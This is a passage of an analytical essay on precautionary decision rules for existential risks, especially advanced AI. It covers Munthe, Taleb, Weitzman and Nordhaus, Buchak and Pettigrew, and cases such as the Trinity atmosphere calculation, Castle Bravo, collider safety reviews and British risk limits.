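With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually becomes more important than learning more. A drug regulator, for instance, asks for a certain set of trials and then decides. Munthe argues that this reasoning fails for existential risks. If the harm would be the end of everything valuable, nothing seems more important than making sure that it won't happen, so there is always a reason to pay for one more study. Each such risk could use up all the resources that people have. Munthe calls the problem of justifying a limit the "black hole challenge" and compares it to Pascal's wager, in which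 any chance of an eternal reward justifies a life of religious devotion.

One answer is that AI catastrophe scenarios have better evidence behind them than religious doctrines do. Munthe replies that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary. This is a serious problem for a rule that forbids every gamble with humanity's existence, because such a rule needs a cut-off to avoid forbidding everything. Someone who gives extinction a very large but finite weight doesn't need a cut-off. They can count a risk for more when the evidence for it is better, and should stop spending on it when the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose $99 billion had already been spent on safety research, and another billion would lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Counting only people now alive, that would prevent 80 expected deaths, and spending the billion on clean water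 would probably save many more people.

Munthe suggests two ways to set a limit. The first depends on whether a "good enough" option is available. A regulator might have ten options, from releasing a technology immediately to never releasing it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth is good enough, anything less careful is irresponsible and anything more careful is much harder to justify. Munthe thinks that what counts as good enough should not depend only on the range of options. If people already lived to 300, almost no extra risk would be worth taking to reach 400. If they lived to 30, no option that kept lifespans at 30 would be good enough. This standard also gives some weight to the claims of the sick, since a treatment for a disease that doctors cannot yet treat justifies less delay than one for a disease they already can. But Munthe has not worked out exactly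 what makes an option good enough.

The second suggestion, which Munthe slightly prefers, is to fix the end point in advance. People are reluctant to start a project that has no end, and reluctant to stop once they have started one. A limit helps with both problems, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

If a pause in AI development ends on a fixed date, companies may then release a system that is still dangerous. If it ends only when someone has shown that the system is safe, it may never end, which brings back the black hole problem. A regulator could set dates for reviewing the evidence and accept a somewhat higher risk at each review, but it would then be trading the chance of catastrophe against the harm of delay. Munthe would probably not object, since he concludes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that decision-makers don't need a precautionary principle, only a policy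 with the proper degree of precaution.

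## Whether ruin, extreme losses or risk aversion make exclusion unnecessary

If decision-makers need only the proper degree of precaution, as Munthe concludes, they may be able to achieve it without ruling out any options. Expected utility theory can look too lenient because it can give little weight to a very large harm that is improbable. This apparent leniency may arise because people apply the theory to one decision at a time, or because they underestimate how bad the worst outcomes are. A rival theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes but still compares every option.

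### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some risks need separate treatment because nobody can recover from the harm. They take the idea of ruin, which for a species means extinction, from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who loses half a fortune can win it back, but one who loses everything has nothing left to bet.

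A small risk of ruin adds up if people keep taking it, as in a long run of AI releases. If each gamble carries a fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance is about 1 percent after 100 gambles, 63 percent after 10,000 and 99.3 percent after 50,000, and it approaches certainty as the gambles continue. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They add that anyone who finds one such gamble reasonable must find the next one reasonable too.

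The arithmetic is correct, but an expected utility maximiser who considers the whole sequence already takes it into account. Suppose a society expects to last 1,000 years, each worth 100. Every year it can take a gamble that raises that year's value to 101 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the society before it receives anything.

| Policy | Expected value of the first year | Expected value of all 1,000 years |
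|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 100 | 100,000 |
| Gamble every year | 100.9 | 63,800 |

A planner who looks only at the current year gambles every time, while one who looks at all 1,000 years refuses the first gamble, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing almost 100,000 is an expected loss of about 100 and the gain is only 1. The second planner would start gambling only when nine years were left. The first planner's mistake is to ignore the future years at stake, and correcting it doesn't require an exclusion rule.

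The two approaches still disagree when the benefits are large. If the gamble doubled the value of each year to 200, gambling every year would be worth about 126,300. Under expected utility theory, this would be better than never gambling, despite a 63 percent chance of ruin within the 1,000 years, but Taleb and his co-authors would forbid the gamble.

Their argument also depends on the risk staying the same. If the first gamble has a 1 percent chance of ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2 percent. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1 percent divided by the number of the gamble, eventual ruin is certain, but the chance reaches one half only after roughly $10^{30}$ gambles. A risk that people take only once doesn't accumulate. Accepting it commits them to accepting another only if the next gamble has at least as much to gain and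 no more risk. For AI, the risk of each release may rise or fall, so the total depends on facts about the technology that can't be derived from the ruin theorem.

Ruin is also certain in the long run if people do nothing, since a large enough asteroid will eventually hit the Earth. But people can change how long they are likely to last. With a constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the average wait for ruin is 10,000 years, and with a risk of 1 in 100 million it is 100 million years. That is a strong reason to prefer the smaller risk, but the two risks differ only in degree. Taleb and his co-authors treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations a day for three billion years. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a threshold below which risks are ignored.

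They also argue that if harm is measured by how much is destroyed and for how long, destruction that lasts forever is infinitely harmful, so any chance of it outweighs every finite gain. This argument doesn't depend on taking the risk repeatedly. But Rendall points out that infinite losses give no guidance when every option might lead to one. Sunstein similarly objects that strong precautionary principles forbid everything. If the loss is enormous but finite, people can still choose, because the policy more likely to cause it is worse. Measuring gains the same way would also make some of them infinite, such as the gain from a technology that permanently removed another threat of extinction.

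Taleb and colleagues would probably reply that people should remove the source of a danger instead of adding a new technology to counter it, because new interventions tend to create new risks. That would count against building advanced AI to protect humanity from other threats. But people can dispute this claim about how interventions usually turn out case by case.

Taleb and his co-authors also limit their principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents are local. The economist Martin Weitzman disagreed about the crops. He argued that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, so plants bred for human purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and his co-authors say that natural selection tests small changes slowly and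 that genetic engineering bypasses this process. Applying a rule against ruin therefore still requires judging which threats are real.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion using expected utility theory. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009), he asks how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change may have destroyed most of what people would otherwise have.

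The argument starts from a standard utility function. If *C* is future consumption as a fraction of today's, then

$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}, \qquad U'(C) = C^{-\eta}$$

where $U'(C)$ is the value of a little extra consumption and *η* measures aversion to risk. Weitzman uses a value of 2 in his numerical examples. Each time consumption halves, an extra unit then becomes four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit and the value of an extra unit rises without limit.

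Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, extreme losses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But people have to infer the width from a limited number of observations, so they can never rule out a wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths produces a Student's *t* curve. It looks much the same in the middle but has thicker tails, so the probability of an extreme loss falls much more slowly as the loss gets larger.

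The theorem follows from multiplying the probabilities by the values. In this illustration, the probability that consumption halves *k* times is proportional to $2^{-k^2}$ with a thin tail and to $1/k^4$ with a thick one.

| Times consumption halves | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × probability, thin tail | Value × probability, thick tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
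| 5 | 1/32 | 1,024 | 0.00003 | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 | about 1 million | almost 0 | 105 |
| 20 | about 1/1 million | about 1.1 trillion | almost 0 | 6.9 million |

The worst cases contribute almost nothing when the tail is thin, but with the thick tail they contribute more and more, so the total is infinite. Collecting more data makes the tail thinner, replacing $k^4$ with a higher power of *k*, but $4^k$ eventually outgrows any power. The result therefore holds for any finite amount of evidence. Expected utility also falls to minus infinity in the same way.

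Weitzman puts a floor under consumption rather than taking the infinity literally, using an analogy with the value economists place on a person's life. Let *λ* be the rate at which people would demand extra consumption for accepting a small chance of catastrophe. If *λ* is 100, they would demand 1 percent more consumption for a 0.01 percent chance. Studies of individual deaths suggest a figure of about 100, and the figure for civilisation is presumably much higher. With *λ* at 1,000, Weitzman calculates that people should pay about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. The same formula gives 33 percent if *λ* is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000. Nobody knows which value of *λ* is right, and it affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation.

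Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", but it doesn't exclude any option. It applies most strongly where people have little relevant experience. It applies less strongly to asteroids, because astronomers know enough about their orbits and past collisions to be fairly confident that a large impact is very improbable. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he thought climate change was more worrying.

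### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem's conditions don't hold in many uncertain situations. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010). One of his objections is to a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If utility behaved this way, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero, even if the probability of impact were $10^{-1,000,000}$. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

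He also shows that a thick tail isn't always enough. In a simplified model, he assumes that the probability of a severe fall in consumption follows a power law, with a parameter *k* that is smaller when the tail is thicker. The expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if

$$\eta > 1 + k$$

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half occurred in about 1 percent of the observations, often because of wars or collapsing commodity prices. His estimates of *k* from this and other data ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If *k* is 3, the theorem holds only if risk aversion is above 4, which is twice the value Weitzman uses.

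This evidence is less decisive than it looks. Nordhaus applies a power law to consumption itself, while Weitzman applies a thick tail to its logarithm. Weitzman's assumption makes near-total losses far more probable, so any positive degree of risk aversion is enough to produce his result. And when a country's economy collapsed between 1950 and 2007, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid, so those disasters may be a poor guide to a global collapse of civilisation.

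Nordhaus's most useful point for decision-making is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the loss from them would be the same under every policy, so it couldn't favour one over another. The theorem would therefore support a halt to AI development only if the halt made the worst outcomes less likely, which someone using an ordinary expected utility calculation would also have to establish.

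Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that analysts can easily remove the infinity by limiting the utility function or cutting off the tail of the probability distribution, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on where they do so. He would keep cost–benefit analysis, but wants economists to try many different assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the results are fragile.

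Nordhaus seems right about the infinity and Weitzman about the fragility. But a large finite loss can justify strong caution even if the person warning of it is probably wrong. Rendall gives the example of fire insurance that costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 if the house burns down. One adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. A homeowner who thinks the first adviser has a 60 percent chance of being right should put the chance of a fire at 0.046 percent, which makes the insurance worth $230. The homeowner should buy it, even though the first adviser's estimate, which is more likely to be right, would make it a waste of money.

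### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory already allows one kind of risk aversion. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certain death of one person each amount to one expected death. Someone who regards a million deaths as more than a million times as bad as one can prefer the certain death and still maximise expected utility. Stefánsson notes that some economists use this kind of comparison, which goes back to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another.

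The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows a further kind. Even after a person has decided how good or bad each outcome is, they may give more weight to the worse outcomes of an option than their probabilities would justify. List an option's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

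$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} R(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by $R(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. *R* is continuous and increasing, with $R(0)=0$ and $R(1)=1$. If $R(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $R(p)=p^2$, an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value instead of half, so the person is averse to risk.

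Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is certain to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. But with $R(p)=p^2$ it is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she should choose the first.

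Buchak's theory adds caution without removing any option. With $R(p)=p^2$, the value of option B in the opening example falls from 89 to −1,000 + 0.9801 × 1,100 ≈ 78, still far above A and C, which are each worth 10. Because *R* is continuous, a small enough chance of catastrophe can always be outweighed, so the theory never reproduces zero tolerance.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew shows that risk aversion doesn't always favour trying to prevent extinction. He considers a donor who can give to a charity that works to reduce the risk of extinction, give to one that works towards a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. Giving to the first would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and giving to the second would raise it by the same amount. Pettigrew judges each possible future by its total pleasure minus its total pain. The last column below gives each future's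 weight in Buchak's formula when $R(p)=p^{1.5}$ and the donor does nothing.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A mediocre or shorter future | $10^{11}$ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

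Preventing extinction makes both the happy and the miserable long futures more likely, in proportion to their original probabilities. For someone who maximises expected utility, the happy future matters a hundred times as much because it is a hundred times as likely, so preventing extinction is the best option. With the risk-adjusted weights, the miserable future matters almost five times as much as the happy one, and Pettigrew calculates that the donor should support the charity that hastens extinction. This requires only moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 species or none as much as seeing about 35 species for certain.

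The result depends on some outcome being worse than extinction. If a miserable future were impossible, preventing extinction would move probability from the worst outcome to better ones, and Buchak's theory would recommend it to anyone, however risk-averse. Risk-averse people favour whatever makes the worst outcome less likely, so two equally risk-averse people can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether extinction is worse than lasting misery.

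Pettigrew finds that changing the initial chance of extinction does not change the conclusion, but that preventing extinction becomes the better choice if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also becomes better if the charity improves the future enough as well as prolonging it, although a more risk-averse donor would need a larger improvement. Pettigrew does not say whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

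Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not averse to risk themselves. He imagines the leader of a group of climbers who are roped together and would be badly injured in a fall. Three of the eight would rather turn back and five would rather go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who are more averse to risk. This fits the moral case for caution when other people's lives are at stake. But Pettigrew rejects Buchak's stricter principle that people should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude whenever they don't know the attitude of the person they are choosing for. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some citizens could reasonably refuse the risk.

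### What exclusion adds and what it costs

An exclusion rule could forbid the donor from hastening extinction. Pettigrew considers the view that obligations rule out some options before anyone compares consequences. For example, people may have an obligation to earlier generations not to end humanity, because those generations sacrificed for the future. He doubts that this obligation would hold if the alternative were universal misery, since earlier generations wanted humanity to continue in good condition.

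A rule based on outcomes gives different answers depending on where the catastrophe line is. In Pettigrew's table, extinction has a small positive value, so a line at zero would count only the miserable future as a catastrophe. The lexical model would then require the donor to hasten extinction, even if the happy future were a billion times as likely as the miserable one. If the line were just above the value of extinction, extinction would also count as a catastrophe, and the model would require the donor to prevent it. Giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe therefore makes the ranking of extinction and misery even more important than it is in Buchak's theory.

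Exclusion does have the advantage of applying only to catastrophes. With a function of the form $R(p)=p^k$, Buchak's theory rejects option B only if *k* is above about 8.5. A birdwatcher with that attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 species at less than a third of the value of seeing one. An exclusion rule with a limit of half a percent rejects B but leaves people free to take ordinary risks.

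A limit on probability also avoids Weitzman's problem of deciding exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and is otherwise worth 100, while doing nothing is worth 0. The project's expected utility is 89 if the catastrophe is worth −1,000, and −901 if it is worth −100,000. A regulator who allows at most a half-percent chance of catastrophe would reject the project in both cases. Rejecting it gives up an expected gain of 89 if the smaller loss is right and avoids an expected loss of 901 if the larger one is, so the rule does better on average than accepting the project if the larger loss has more than about a 9 percent chance of being right. But a regulator who could state that chance could calculate the project's expected utility directly and wouldn't need the rule.

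The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule ignores the size of the benefit. If the project were worth 100,000 when it went well, its expected utility would be about 98,000 even on the more pessimistic figure, and the rule would still reject it. The rule is most useful when people agree on the probability of a catastrophe and disagree about how bad it would be, but with advanced AI they often disagree mainly about the probability.

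## Past decisions, safety limits and public attitudes

People also disagree about the probability of catastrophe in fields other than AI. Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, and regulators routinely set limits on deadly risks. These decisions can't prove what should have been done, since a reckless gamble can still turn out well. The record is also biased, because a failed gamble with extinction would leave no one to record it. But it shows how well estimates of catastrophic risk have held up, whether anyone has made an exclusion rule work in practice, and whether people's judgements about different risks are consistent.

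### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion might make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

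The best-known analysis is a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain its reasoning in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists based an estimate on the size of the nuclei, and this estimate turned out to be too high. Even with this overestimate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter.

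They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they could not exclude some more complicated form of burning, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström treats this caveat as a sign that the first atomic test, Trinity, went ahead despite unresolved doubts. The dates don't support that, because the test was in July 1945, a year before the report. Bethe also insisted that the answer was already clear by the time of the test. The relevant measurements, however, came later. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and other nuclei, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. The results confirmed that the theorists had been right. A rule that excluded dangerous options until someone had tested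 them would have required those measurements before Trinity.

Häggström's comparison with AI doesn't depend on the dates. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources. It released the model even though it also wrote that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

### Compton's three in a million

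Compton is often credited with a numerical limit on the risk of ending the world. The source is a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower (quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's.

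The number is not based on any known calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected the article, but this is weak evidence because Compton died only three years after the article appeared.

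If Buck reported him correctly, Compton held two incompatible views. He told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which sounds like zero tolerance, but he also set a limit of three in a million, which allows some risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent notes that the article caused no controversy at the time. Readers may have found the risk acceptable in a war against Hitler, or few of them may have thought about it.

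The physicist Max Tegmark calls the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it, and has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90 percent. The name is unfortunate because Compton's original figure has little support. A company asked for a number could also give one with little support, as Compton may have done.

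In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently. He also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone, which again raises the problem of consent.

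### Castle Bravo and mistaken models

Nine years after Trinity, American weapons scientists made a serious mistake about a similar kind of reaction. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure and that the number of deaths is disputed.

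The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers assumed that lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion and that lithium-7 would do nothing, but the lithium-7 contributed more energy. Ord observes that the scientists had spent much longer on this calculation than on the earlier one about the atmosphere, and knew more about the physics by then. He argues that the chance of a major error in the atmosphere calculation needed to be below 1 percent, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be that confident.

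A small chance of error matters because it can be far larger than the risk that the calculation gives. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the calculation is sound, *q* the probability if it is flawed, and *e* the chance that it is flawed. The total probability is

$$P = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculated figure would barely change the total. Anyone who applies a very low limit to a calculated risk, as some versions of the exclusion rule require, has to show that the calculation is at least that reliable.

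Castle Bravo is not a perfect parallel, though. Its designers were trying to predict the yield as accurately as they could, so an error in either direction would make their prediction wrong. The physicists who studied the atmosphere used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so their calculation could contain several errors and still reach the right conclusion. Bethe also had an independent argument, and two arguments that rest on different assumptions are much less likely to both be wrong than a single argument is. Bethe (2020), first published in 1946, compares the material around a bomb with the inside of a star. Nuclear reactions would be rarer around the bomb, and even in the Sun they would take several million years to use up the carbon.

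Sometimes the experts are right about the danger and the organisation ignores them. Price describes the evening before the loss of the *Challenger* shuttle. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, and their managers recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

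### The safety of particle colliders

In 1999 there was public concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which was about to start colliding gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The most serious worry was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups, one working for Brookhaven and one at CERN, also looked for evidence that didn't rely entirely on theory.

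Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If such collisions could produce dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived, and astronomers would see stars being destroyed. The groups used this evidence to derive upper limits on the risk from ten years of experiments. Kent multiplied those limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

| Review | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at the limit |
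|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The Brookhaven group had at first described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group said its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times the limit of 2 in 100 million per run is 1, so the result did not rule out certain destruction within that period. After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven group removed its reassuring remarks, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent believes the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original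 version, to which Brookhaven's website still directed readers in April 2003.

Kent proposes testing an upper limit of this sort by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk equalled it. Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so Kent thinks nobody should have found the CERN result sufficient on its own. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

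The multiplication is valid, but the figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and if accepted physics is right, the true risk is zero. Suppose the theoretical arguments had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the CERN limit held even if they were. The expected number of deaths would then fall from 120 to 0.012. Kent warns against combining the arguments this simply, because the cosmic-ray limits also depend on some theory, and a failure in one argument might undermine the other.

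Another defence compares a new risk with those that people already face. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per year. The CERN limit works out at a fifth of that. Such a comparison can show that a risk is small compared with natural ones, but the experiment's benefits still have to justify adding to them.

The debate about the Large Hadron Collider produced a better review. Critics noticed that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, but one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, yet have survived. This was a stronger argument for safety, but it persuaded few of the critics to drop their opposition.

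Nothing comparable is available for advanced AI. It has no natural equivalent that has been occurring for billions of years, and no well-tested theory implies that the risk is zero. Kent's procedural advice is easier to apply to AI. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it.

### Hard limits followed by weighing costs

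Some regulators already use a two-step procedure much like the threshold version of the exclusion rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplaces and industrial sites, divides risks into three regions according to a person's annual chance of being killed (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001).

| Region | Annual risk of death | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
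| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop, or reduce the risk, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action |

In the middle region, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a roof fall. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to an annual risk of death of 1 in 20,000, which amounts to one expected death over 20 years. A new valve would halve the risk. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit over that period is worth £1 million. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit,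 the company would have to install the valve even if it cost £2.5 million.

The system shows that an exclusion rule can work in practice without forbidding everything. Regulators make it workable by allowing exceptions and by judging each site or job largely on its own, although Stefánsson's example of the two farm chemicals shows that judging risks separately can let the total exceed the limit. The numbers have no deep justification. The Executive chose 1 in 1,000 because it was about the most risk that British workers ordinarily accepted. That makes the limit realistic, but it isn't independent evidence that workers *ought* to accept such a risk.

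Limits on the risk to each individual are a poor guide to catastrophes. An AI system with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing everyone would impose the same risk on each person as a chemical plant at the edge of the unacceptable region, but it would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. The Executive therefore has a separate limit for large accidents, and regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit is still far too lenient for extinction, unless the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises.

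Kent makes such an adjustment using British rules on nuclear waste. These cap the annual risk of serious harm to the most exposed people at 1 in 100,000, and require operators to keep looking for improvements until the risk is below 1 in a million. An accident of this kind would typically kill about five people. Scaling this limit to the whole population gives about $10^{-15}$ per year. Kent then supposes that extinction would also prevent $10^{17}$ future lives, which lowers the limit to $10^{-22}$. The table applies three of these approaches to a present population of 8 billion.

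| Starting point | Highest annual chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Executive's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Its limit for 50 deaths, scaled by the number of deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Kent's scaling of the nuclear waste rules | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 |

The strictest of these three limits is 100 billion times lower than the most lenient, though all three come from British safety policy. Existing limits therefore can't settle what risk of extinction is acceptable. Kent's critics also complain that limits like his would stop many ordinary activities. He replies that people should first try to meet them, and that further research could almost certainly have given much lower upper bounds on the risk from the Brookhaven collider. This is a fair reply for a collider, which can wait. But it doesn't help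 with most new technologies, because it seems likely that nobody could ever show their risk to be as low as $10^{-15}$.

### Attitudes to deaths in a single disaster

Kent's scaling assumes that a disaster that kills *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as a single death, which he presents as a principle of risk analysis. Experiments give little support to the common belief that the public dreads large accidents out of proportion to the number of victims.

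In a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes examined two reasons people might pay more to prevent a death there than on the roads. One was that an Underground accident can kill many people at once, and the other was the setting, deep below ground and outside the passenger's control. They found that people valued Underground safety about 50% more than road safety, because of the setting rather than the possible size of an accident.

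Christoph Rheinberger tested this more directly in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010). He asked members of the public and experts on natural hazards to evaluate risks involving 1 to 100 deaths. Someone with a special aversion to catastrophe would prefer one certain death to a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths. Neither group showed this aversion.

Governments nevertheless react much more strongly to many deaths in one disaster than to the same number of separate deaths. In 1984, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff suggested that this is because an accident can signal that a technology is more dangerous than people had thought. Its social effects then depend on what people learn from it as well as on how many it kills. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry.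 An expected utility maximiser can take such effects into account without an exclusion rule.

These findings weaken the claim that ordinary people already treat catastrophes as a separate category. But 100 deaths is far from extinction, and people might treat the two differently. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants wanted to prevent extinction, but they didn't think going from 80 percent to 100 percent was a larger loss than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent. More did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and most did when told that survival would lead to an extremely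 good future.

People's first answers thus seem to reflect the deaths they can picture. It isn't obvious which answer should carry more weight, because the prompt may have made participants notice something important they had overlooked, or it may have steered them towards the researchers' concerns. The study does show that common opinion doesn't support drawing the catastrophe line exactly at extinction.

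### Opinion polls on superhuman AI

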